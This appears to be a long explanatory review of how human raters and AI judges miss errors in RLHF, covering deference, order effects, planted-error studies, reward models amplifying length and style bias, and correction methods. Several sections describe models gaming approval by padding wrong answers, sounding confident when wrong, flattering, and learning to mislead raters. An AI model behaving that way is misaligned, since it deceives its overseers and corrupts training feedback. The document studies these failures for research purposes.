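Deferring to a source that is usually right is often rational. Suppose a rater is right 55% of the time on two-choice questions, the model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model is right about 71% of the time, so the rater should adopt its answer. If she only wants the correct answer, it would be unfair to call this a bias.

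A developer who asks a rater to evaluate a model wants her to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model is right 75% of the time and she always defers to it, her judgments are 75% accurate, but she catches none of the 25 wrong answers in every 100. Because she approves every answer, her ratings give training no signal about which answers to produce.

Suppose another rater researches each question without seeing the model's answer and is right 72% of the time. Comparing her conclusions with the model's would flag 18 of the 25 wrong answers, along with 21 of the 75 right ones. She is slightly less accurate than the rater who defers, but much more useful, because the answer is right 89% of the time when she and the model agree, and a developer can send the disagreements to someone else.

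Real raters would catch fewer errors than this, because questions that mislead a model often mislead people too. The comparison still shows why overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a rater. When the model is good, deferring to it gives the highest overall accuracy but catches none of its errors. GPT-4 was wrong on a quarter of Recchia and colleagues' questions. If a model were wrong on only 2%, it would be even more sensible for an individual rater to defer instead of looking for the remaining mistakes.

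Hiding the answer isn't always possible. Someone comparing two essays has to read both. Recchia and colleagues add that evaluators may be able to guess what a model would say. A person investigating whether a model is telling the truth about its own goals, for example, already knows that it will claim to be safe.

### Which answer comes first

When a rater compares two answers, the one they see first could become the standard for judging the other. Most of the recent measurements of such order effects are of AI judges.

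The usual test is to swap the answers and ask again. In *EduBench* (2025), which compares models on educational tasks, GPT-4o chose the first answer three to seven times as often as the second. In *LCES* (2025), Mistral-7B, a small model, changed its verdict on 51.4% of pairs of student essays when the order changed, while larger models were more consistent. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that AI judges favoured the first answer in every language and on every criterion it tested, including truthfulness and safety.

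Comparing a judge's scores for the same two replies in both orders separates its preference for order from its preference for content. Let s(c, r) be the score when the reply people chose comes first, and s(r, c) the score when the rejected reply comes first. A positive score favours the first reply.

Content part = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

Order part = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

If a judge's scores for the two orders are 2 and 1, it picks the first reply both times. The content part of the scores is 0.5 in favour of the reply people chose, and the order part is 1.5. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) separated the two parts for an evaluator trained on preference pairs and found that the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. With the order part removed, the evaluator agreed with people's choices 64.7% of the time.

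The order of the criteria can also matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had AI judges score stories and summaries on several criteria at once and varied which criterion came first. A criterion's position significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests, and swapping the order of the answers would not correct this.

These results don't show that people have the same habits, or that they would favour the first answer rather than the most recent one. Developers can largely avoid the problem without knowing this, by randomizing the order of the answers. Suppose raters pick the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If one model's answers always come first, it wins 60% of the comparisons, but if a coin toss decides the order, it wins 50%. Randomizing turns the bias into noise, but it can't do this when every rater reads a wrong answer before checking it, because no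 order of presentation would push half of them the other way.

### Experts reviewing AI answers

A specialist has more knowledge to check the model's answer against than a freelancer searching the web, but there is less evidence about experts. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rosbach and colleagues that observed confirmation bias when AI was used in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue. In their own experiment, neither medical nor legal experience significantly predicted how much probability participants assigned to the correct answer. This is weak evidence about experts, because only 16 people reported medical experience and 10 reported legal experience, and legal training doesn't help with questions about surgery or Lojban.

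In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, the benefit of seeing an AI's answer depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the two together tended to beat either alone. When the AI was better, people working with it tended to do worse than the AI alone. Working together hurt performance most when the task was making decisions and improved it when the task was creating content.

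A cardiologist who reviews a weak model's draft on heart failure can recognize its errors and use whatever it adds. This becomes harder as the model improves, and it is already harder when the draft is about a neighbouring specialty. Reviewing a draft also directs her attention to what the model wrote. She may correct a wrong dose but never think of a drug interaction that the draft leaves out, although she would have mentioned it if she had written the answer from scratch.

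## Time pressure, limited checking and missed errors

To find an error, a rater has to check the statement that contains it and recognize that the statement is false. A cardiologist who knows the right dose of a drug can still miss a wrong one if she skims that line. Many raters check very few statements, and those who check more may not know enough to recognize a mistake.

### Why raters check so little

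When raters earn a fixed fee per rating, checking facts lowers their hourly pay. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 per pair of answers, which came to about £13 an hour. Looking up four facts for each pair, at two minutes each, would have cut that to about £3.30. An hourly wage avoids this problem, but a target number of ratings per hour would again discourage checking.

Raters also rarely face consequences for missing an error. Developers use raters because they don't already know which answers are wrong, so they may judge raters by how often they agree with one another or with the developer's own researchers. This can penalize careful work, because a rater who finds an error that most others overlook will disagree with them and look less reliable.

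### What a few checks can catch

Suppose an answer contains k claims and exactly one is wrong. A rater checks m of them at random, and if she checks the wrong one, she recognizes the error with probability d. Her chance of finding it is:

Detection rate = d × m/k

If an evaluator checks four of an answer's 20 claims at random and has a 70% chance of recognizing the one error when she checks it, she has a 14% chance of catching it. If the answer has 40 claims and she still checks four, the chance falls to 7%.

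Longer answers often contain more errors. If the 40-claim answer has two wrong claims, her chance of catching at least one is back to about 14%. So a model could double both the length of its answers and the number of errors in them without making a rater more likely to find one.

Raters don't choose at random which claims to check, because cues affect where they look. Suppose 10 of the 20 claims sound assured and 10 sound doubtful, and the rater uses three of her four checks on the doubtful ones. She will catch 21% of errors in doubtful claims and 7% of those in assured ones. If 80% of errors are in the doubtful claims, this strategy raises her overall detection rate to about 18%. But if training teaches the model to sound sure when it is wrong, and 80% of errors end up in the assured claims, the same strategy catches only about 10%.

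A confident tone may also reduce the number of checks, as Sah and her co-authors' experiment with advisers suggests.

The less often raters find errors, the more their biases matter. Suppose a rater compares a plain, correct answer with a polished one that contains an error. If she finds the error, she picks the plain answer. Otherwise, she picks the polished one 62% of the time. The wrong answer then wins 31% of comparisons if she detects 50% of errors, and 53% if she detects 14%. In the second case, a reward model trained on her choices learns to score the wrong answer higher. The wrong answer wins most comparisons whenever the detection rate is below about 19%.

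Adding raters helps only if developers act even when just one rater objects. If three raters each have an independent 14% chance of finding an error, there is a 36% chance that at least one finds it but only a 5% chance that a majority does. Real raters would probably do worse than 36%, because the same cue can lead all three to miss the error.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

Medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts to test how many their reviewers miss. Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' identities from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed this number.

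*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger test with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major errors. They reported an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% of the errors. They most often found biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper.

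These figures count only the errors reviewers wrote down. They may have noticed more, since a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight others. However, reviewers who rejected a paper reported more errors than the others did, so such underreporting is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers of real reports of randomized trials identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies, slightly worse than the results for planted errors.

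According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, the *BMJ* reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on each manuscript if they had received training and 109 minutes if they hadn't, which was not a significant difference. Raters won't necessarily miss 70% of errors as these reviewers did, because research papers are longer and more difficult than most model answers. But the results show that about two hours and relevant expertise don't guarantee a thorough check.

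Training the reviewers helped a little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.2 to 0.9 errors. The evidence is from a single trial, and Cochrane rates it as low-certainty. According to ASAPbio, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection.

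A reviewer who misses most errors can still recognize a very bad paper. If she has an independent 29% chance of finding each of nine errors, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the paper has only one error, she will miss it 71% of the time. As models improve, more of their wrong answers will probably have only one error.

### When errors are rare

People may also be more likely to miss something when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which making targets rarer raised the share people missed from 10% to 30–40%. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as many targets when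 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and security officers show the effect too.

A leading explanation is that people who expect to find nothing give up sooner and demand more evidence before they call something a target. This lowers both m and d in the detection formula. Their attention may also drift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

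If the effect carries over to reading, a rater will miss a larger share of errors when one answer in fifty contains an error than when every second answer does. As errors become rarer, the rater might need to be more careful just to catch the same share of them, while the model's good record makes care seem unnecessary.

The effect seems to depend on feedback, though, so raters who get none might not show it. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people looked for road hazards or abnormal blood cells. Rarity made them more reluctant to report a target only if they were told after each trial whether they had been right. Feedback shows people how rare targets are. In some classification tasks without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and people began to count borderline cases as targets.

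Since raters rarely learn whether they were right, they might start marking trivial errors when serious ones are rare. An experiment could test this by varying the share of wrong answers that raters see, with and without feedback.

Making people slow down does not seem to help them detect rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes seven attempts to improve detection, including forcing slower responses. The only one that worked was adding bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms.

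Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among shapes like an L. For 50 of the students, they scattered 50 extra trials with a known target through the task and gave feedback on those trials only. These students found more of the real targets than they did without the extra trials, with hardly any false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the extra trials mainly improved detection of whichever kind Becker and colleagues had planted more often. Airports already do something similar with software that adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags.

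A developer could likewise mix answers with known errors into a rater's work, and the errors would have to resemble the ones it wants raters to find. If the planted errors were all wrong dates, raters might get better at checking dates but not at noticing a missing safety warning. The developer could also pay a bonus for each planted error found. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better with unequal rewards than with equal ones.

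### Experts checking model answers

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recent figures for experts. It contains five datasets of correct and flawed solutions, with expert notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. Researchers can use these notes to test whether a reviewer who rejects a solution has found the real problem.

Some of the errors arose naturally in model outputs, and others were planted. In 2024, OpenAI also had contractors insert subtle bugs into model-written code to train models to write critiques.

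| What experts checked | Correct items they accepted | Flawed items they flagged | Flawed items where they named the right flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions (one clinician) | 92% | 44% | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 92% | 90% | 85% |
| Sentences about law (one attorney) | 96% | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about Lojban (one expert) | 99% | 87% | 87% |
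| Computer programs (one programmer) | 99% | 98% | not measured |
| Arguments about whether a program works (one programmer) | 93% | 92% | 60% |

The medical exam result is the most worrying, since clinicians caught only 44% of the flawed answers, and the answers they accepted were correct only 39% of the time. But Recchia and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that GPT-4 found hard, so about 80% of its answers were wrong. With a normal mix of questions, accepted answers would be correct much more often, and clinicians might also catch a larger share of the flawed ones if ordinary errors are easier to spot.

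The official exam answers may not always be right either. The exam was American, while most of the clinicians who annotated the dataset worked in the UK. Recchia and colleagues dropped 97 of the 319 questions because neither of the two annotating clinicians gave the official answer.

The results for single sentences look much better, and the detection formula suggests one reason. A reviewer who has to judge every sentence can't skip the wrong one, so m equals k and detection depends only on her ability to recognize errors. The results aren't directly comparable, though, because the tests left out sentences on which the original annotators disagreed, and those were probably the hardest. The surgery figures also rest on only 39 flawed sentences.

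Judging every sentence also produces more false alarms. The attorneys wrongly rejected about 4% of the correct sentences. The legal answers averaged 13 sentences, so if the attorneys' mistakes were independent, an answer of that length with no errors would have a 38% chance of having at least one sentence wrongly rejected.

The programmers' near-perfect score fits the idea that people catch more errors when they can test a claim directly. The programmers had to provide a test case the program would fail if they judged it wrong, or four it would pass if they judged it right. Raters can't test a medical explanation this way.

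Even experts may notice an error without identifying it correctly. Attorneys flagged 82% of flawed sentences but named the right flaw in only 59%. Some of this gap may come from the grading, since an AI model decided whether an expert's explanation matched the reference, and two lawyers can describe the same problem differently.

Programmers did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program through bad reasoning, naming the flaw in only 26% of them. This figure is low partly because, in most cases, only one of the two original annotators had noticed a flaw, and Recchia and colleagues scored the other annotator against that person's comments. Still, it is plausible that people examine an argument less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

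Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added newer models in the peer-reviewed version of *FindTheFlaws*. The best model, OpenAI's o3, identified the right error in 80% of the flawed medical answers, while the clinicians did so in 34%. On the surgery sentences, the best model did about as well as the clinicians. So on some tasks AI reviewers could already find more errors than a single expert, although they may share blind spots with the models they review.

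### Lack of time or lack of knowledge

A rater may miss an error because she never checked the claim or because she checked it and couldn't tell it was wrong. One way to find out which is to point to the claim afterwards and ask her whether it is true. She needed more time or better directions if she now sees the error, and more knowledge if she doesn't.

The distinction determines what a developer gains by paying raters to spend longer. The table applies the detection formula to a 20-claim answer with one error, for a rater who recognizes 70% of the errors in the claims she checks and one who recognizes 30%.

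| Claims checked | Detection rate if d = 0.7 | Detection rate if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 6% |
| 8 | 28% | 12% |
| 20 | 70% | 30% |

Extra time helps both raters until they have checked every claim. After that, only more knowledge or better sources can raise the detection rate. The less knowledgeable rater can check all 20 claims and still do barely better than the more knowledgeable rater with eight checks.

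The clinicians who annotated the medical exam answers seem to have lacked knowledge more than time. They could use the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet their own answers matched the official one only 51% to 59% of the time. Some mismatches may reflect differences between British and American practice. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers for about 20 minutes also seem to have lacked knowledge more than time, since they were no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer.

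Peer reviewers had nearly two hours and presumably knew what biased randomization was, but many didn't report it. They may have needed someone to tell them where to look. *FindTheFlaws* describes a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working unassisted. A good critique directs a rater's few checks to the claims most likely to be wrong, but a misleading one could direct the rater away from them.

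Telling reviewers how often the model is wrong might also help. Partway through the medical annotation, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that GPT-4 had got only 20% of these questions right. For the one clinician who answered all 319 questions, agreement with GPT-4 fell from 69% before the warning to 58% afterwards, while agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians, who shared the second set of annotations, showed no significant change. The questions before and after the warning were different, so this is only weak evidence that the warning worked.

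### Stress and the state of the rater

Tired or distressed raters may judge answers differently than they otherwise would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress could change what raters prefer, and that this change could carry over into the reward model. They present this as a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, and make no claim about how any particular model was trained.

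One extension of the Bradley-Terry formula lets an answer's score depend on the rater's state. The preference data then reflects an average over the raters' states. Suppose rested raters choose the more accurate of two answers 70% of the time and exhausted raters choose it 45% of the time. If exhausted raters produce 60% of the data, the more accurate answer wins 55% of comparisons.

Random errors from individual raters' bad days would average out, but raters who work for the same vendor, with the same quotas and the same upsetting material, may all shift their ratings in the same direction and still pass a quality check based on agreement.

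The evidence that this happens is limited. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public reports of psychological strain come from people who moderate content or label it for safety, and that much less is known about people who compare model answers. The strain could carry over if the same workers do both jobs.

They suggest that raters under strain may come to favour an intense style of emotional support, and propose auditing models for it. Finding that style in a model would be weak evidence for their theory, because rested raters and ordinary users may like it too.

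A more informative test would give raters the same comparisons early and late in a shift, including some with known errors. If tired raters check fewer claims, they will miss more errors and rely more on cues, even if their preferences haven't changed. Outside researchers can rarely do this analysis with existing data. Preference datasets often include timestamps, but they don't reliably identify raters, and information on workload and breaks is usually unavailable.

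## How reward models copy and exaggerate raters' biases

A reward model can learn a rule that none of the raters followed. If raters usually choose the longer answer, the model can predict many of their choices from length alone, even if they had other reasons for them. Length is easier for a model to measure than, for example, whether a drug dose is correct.

### Learning the easier rule

Suppose raters compare five pairs of answers about medicines and choose the correct one every time:

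| Pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct, 200 words | Wrong, 120 words |
| 2 | Correct, 180 words | Wrong, 90 words |
| 3 | Correct, 150 words | Wrong, 100 words |
| 4 | Correct, 210 words | Wrong, 130 words |
| 5 | Correct, 80 words | Wrong, 160 words |

The longer answer wins four times out of five. If a reward model can't recognize the errors, it fits the data best by scoring the longer answer about 1.4 higher, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts that lead into an 80% win rate.

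That prediction is not exaggerated, but the model now scores the longer answer higher in all five pairs, including the pair where the longer answer is wrong. A language model trained on these scores can get higher scores by padding its wrong answers, although the raters never cared about length. A mild bias has the same effect. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, this reward model will score the longer one higher every time.

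Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealized reward model that reproduces the raters' choice probabilities exactly, so it favours agreement only if the raters do. They leave out the limits on data and model capacity that let the reward model in the example exaggerate its raters' bias.

Real reward models do seem to learn the easy rule first. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, using users' votes as labels. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the longer answer had more votes, but only 57% where the shorter one did. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second slowly rose.

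More data and larger models generally made the predictions less dependent on length and formatting, but the predictions still tracked style more closely than the votes did.

A reward model that relies less on style can also score worse on a test whose labels favour style. More training brought no clear improvement on votes from Chatbot Arena or labels from GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues suspect that style bias in these labels is part of the reason. Adjusting for style changed the results on both tests but barely changed them on HelpSteer2, a dataset from trained annotators with strict quality control. Careful annotation may therefore reduce the influence of style, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

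### Where people don't share the model's taste

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had people and reward models judge the same pairs of answers. The answers in each pair differed mainly in one feature (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness). To make a pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. In one example, adding jargon changed "healthy blood pressure" to "hemodynamic homeostasis". Each pair consisted of the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting were present in both answers.

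Each feature had 100 pairs, and each pair received three human judgments. Paid participants judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the pairs for vagueness, because those questions often required knowledge of language-processing research. Four open reward models scored the same pairs.

| Feature added | How often reward models preferred it | How often people preferred it |
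|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |

People rejected the longer version about two-thirds of the time, so these raters' preferences don't explain the models' preference for length. The reward models were nearly neutral on jargon, slightly favouring the plain version, but they didn't share people's strong dislike of unnecessary technical language. On structure, the models' preference matched people's.

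Similar averages can hide disagreement about particular answers. Reward models and people preferred the sycophantic version about equally often, but they disagreed on 40.6% of those pairs. Two judges picking at random would disagree on 50%.

The samples were small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 26 points. The 33.7% for length is 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The rewriting changed more than intended. In one published example, a longer answer about exercise also adds facts about jogging and cortisol and uses more technical words. Participants had to write a justification for each choice, which may have made them more careful than typical raters.

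Arena voters may have preferred long answers because those answers contained more useful information, whereas most of the extra length here was padding. That could explain why these results seem to conflict with the Arena votes.

The same explanation could account for the reward models' tolerance of jargon. All four learned from a preference dataset called Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, an answer won 54.4% of the time when it alone contained jargon and 65.5% of the time when it alone was structured. If technical answers in this data were often better for other reasons, a reward model could learn to reward the jargon itself.

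That evidence is only correlational, and not all of Skywork's labels are human choices. Skywork includes OffsetBias, a dataset of deliberately flawed answers designed to mislead reward models. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause, because adding a small number of biased pairs created a strong preference for lists.

### How much of RLHF's gain was length

Once a reward model favours length, a language model can raise its score just by writing more. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this in *A Long Way to Go*, using 7-billion-parameter models and three datasets. Only the WebGPT dataset contained preferences from hired raters. Of the other two, one used StackExchange votes and the other used automatically generated preferences.

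On the WebGPT questions, RLHF increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate the effect of length, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. The reward gain within bands was only 2% of the total gain, compared with 27% for the generated preferences and 53% for StackExchange.

The 2% is a rough estimate, because few WebGPT answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and 15% of the gain remained.

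They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as the model trained with the real reward model (58%). The comparisons were made by AI judges, which may themselves favour longer answers.

But length can't be the whole explanation. The model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens per answer. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drift discouraged repetitive padding and led the model to write more descriptive answers instead.

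Another test showed that the WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length. When the researchers balanced its training data by length, its accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. These were small models in 2023, so the results are a poor guide to how much length matters in training today.

### Correcting a known bias

Developers can train a reward model to ignore a feature by using counterfactual pairs, which show what an answer would look like with the feature added or removed. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added it to the rejected answer and kept that answer marked as rejected. They used between 500 and 1,000 new pairs per feature. On average, the share of test pairs on which reward models' rankings differed from people's fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general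 benchmark almost stayed the same.

Most of that improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by about 23 and 17 points. Disagreement fell by only 3 points for length. It went up by nearly 5 points for structure and nearly 4 for sycophancy, though chance could explain all three of these changes. A rise is plausible because the new pairs put the feature only in the losing answer, which trains the model to score a list lower, for example, even where people find it useful.

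*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses counterfactual pairs that differ in length but have the same content. It also uses pairs of equal length in which one version has worse content, for instance because details were removed, so that the reward model also has to learn about quality.

In one study, researchers began with about 50,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was longer. In 47% of the pairs, changing only the length usually reversed which answer an existing reward model scored higher. Because the researchers had chosen pairs where length could matter, 47% is not a general rate.

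Training with the new pairs raised the language model's length-adjusted win rate from 19% to 37% and made its answers about 45% shorter. On Arena pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, the corrected reward model agreed with them 49% of the time, up from 25%. It no longer systematically chose the longer answer, but it was no better than chance at picking the one people preferred. All the models Kim and colleagues trained were small, with about 3 billion parameters.

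*One Bias After Another* describes a way to correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Before scoring an answer, a reward model represents it as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average these lists for long correct answers and for short correct answers. The difference between the averages gives a direction, p, that represents length, and they remove that part of h:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

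If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected list is (0, 4), so the score can no longer depend on the first number. The method worked for biases involving length, hedging and answer order, but did not work well for sycophancy or for preferences for particular models' writing styles, which a single direction doesn't seem to capture.

The same tests showed that developers can overcorrect. Several newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, tended to penalize length instead. They could score a short, wrong solution to a school mathematics problem higher than a long, correct one.

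Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the original pairs but give less weight to choices that look biased. They add a rationality parameter, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β·(rA − rB))

When β is near 0, a choice tells the reward model almost nothing about which answer is better. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, which determines β:

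β = sigmoid(k·(θ − D))

Here θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls as D rises. If k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with a 20% chance of being biased gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05.

One experiment used questions with known answers, designed to trigger errors such as anchoring. Simulated raters preferred the biased answer in three out of four comparisons. When β was the same for every pair, the trained model gave the correct answer only about 1.7% of the time, even though that answer had won a quarter of the comparisons. When β varied between pairs, the model was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training.

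No human raters made these choices, and the method worked only when the AI judge could recognize the bias. Results improved by more than 80 points for each of the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified most reliably, but by at most one point for the four it could barely identify. A judge that also favors confident prose would give full weight to choices that raters made because the prose was confident.

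Counterfactual pairs, length penalties and removing a direction all require developers to know which feature to correct. Horter and colleagues need less advance knowledge about each choice, but they still used 20 labelled examples of each kind of bias to calibrate the judge on their larger dataset. Training on more data, as in *WorldPM*, requires no list of biases. Combining several reward models or limiting very large rewards doesn't require one either, but *One Bias After Another* notes that these methods can't target a particular feature. Combining reward models probably protects little against biases when they all learned from the same biased choices.

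### When pressure moves to another feature

When a developer stops rewarding length, the language model could exploit another cue instead of becoming more accurate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a small Llama model with a reward penalty for every token it wrote.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
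| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Confidence and accuracy stayed about the same in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

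Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization moved from making answers longer to making them sound more confident. This is plausible, since hedges take up words and reward models tend to prefer answers without them. But accuracy could have fallen for another reason, because a penalty on length also discourages a model from working through a question before answering.

A length penalty could also favor flattery. One study examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and prompt.

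A standard test of a reward model can miss such side effects, because it uses a fixed set of answers while training keeps producing new ones. The researchers re-examined a published correction for length. When they pooled answers to many prompts, the correction seemed to work, and the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares a language model's answers to the same prompt with each other. Among such answers, all four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before.

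They also prove that no score based only on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere. The same corrected reward model can help one starting language model and harm another, because the two tend to write different answers. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

A survey of 30 published works on correcting reward models' biases found that none reported enough evidence to rule out the bias shifting to another feature. It recommends using the corrected reward model to train a language model or select its answers, then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. Developers would still miss a shift to a feature they hadn't thought to measure.

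### Whether AI judges share human biases

AI judges respond to many of the same cues as people, sometimes more strongly. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites experiments in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and AI judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested AI judges that handle images as well as text and found that some strongly favoured a wordier answer with the same meaning.

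The AI judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did worse on sycophancy than the reward models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for human raters. Replacing such raters with AI judges could therefore make sycophancy worse.

AI judges may also be worse than people at distinguishing long answers from wordy ones. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. A long answer isn't verbose if it needs the words, and the human raters seem to have taken this into account more often.

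Language-model judges also show a bias close to the authority heuristic. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges preferred answers labelled as an expert's to those labelled as a person's, and preferred both to answers labelled as a language model's. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first by 18 percentage points. The judges did not cite the source label in their written reasons, so reading them would not reveal the bias.

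A convincing explanation can sway an AI judge even when the answer stays the same. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed and found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. A model could therefore mislead such a judge without being trained or instructed to persuade.

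Other biases have no obvious equivalent among paid human raters. The judges in *MM-JudgeBias* tended to favour their own answers. In the study of 25 models, AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not.

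## Whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Training on approval could teach a model to make the kinds of errors that raters miss. If so, a wrong answer would be more likely to win approval after training than before, and approval would rise by more than any gain in correctness could explain.

### What would count as evidence

Approval figures alone can't show whether training made wrong answers more convincing. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and raters approve 45 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, for a total of 65. After training, they approve 75. The model may now get 70 questions right, with raters approving 63 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Or it may still get 50 right, with raters approving 45 of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones. The developer needs gold labels to see that the false positive rate stayed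 at 40% in the first case and rose to 60% in the second.

A rising false positive rate can be misleading too, because training may have removed the mistakes raters catch most easily. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training. They also need a control, such as a model trained on correctness instead of approval, because any further training might change how a model writes.

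### Raters with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with all of these features, using two tasks and models with 7 billion parameters.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had decided on the correct answers. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

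The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one using a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of arguments about the stories and the other using a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward to imitate the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

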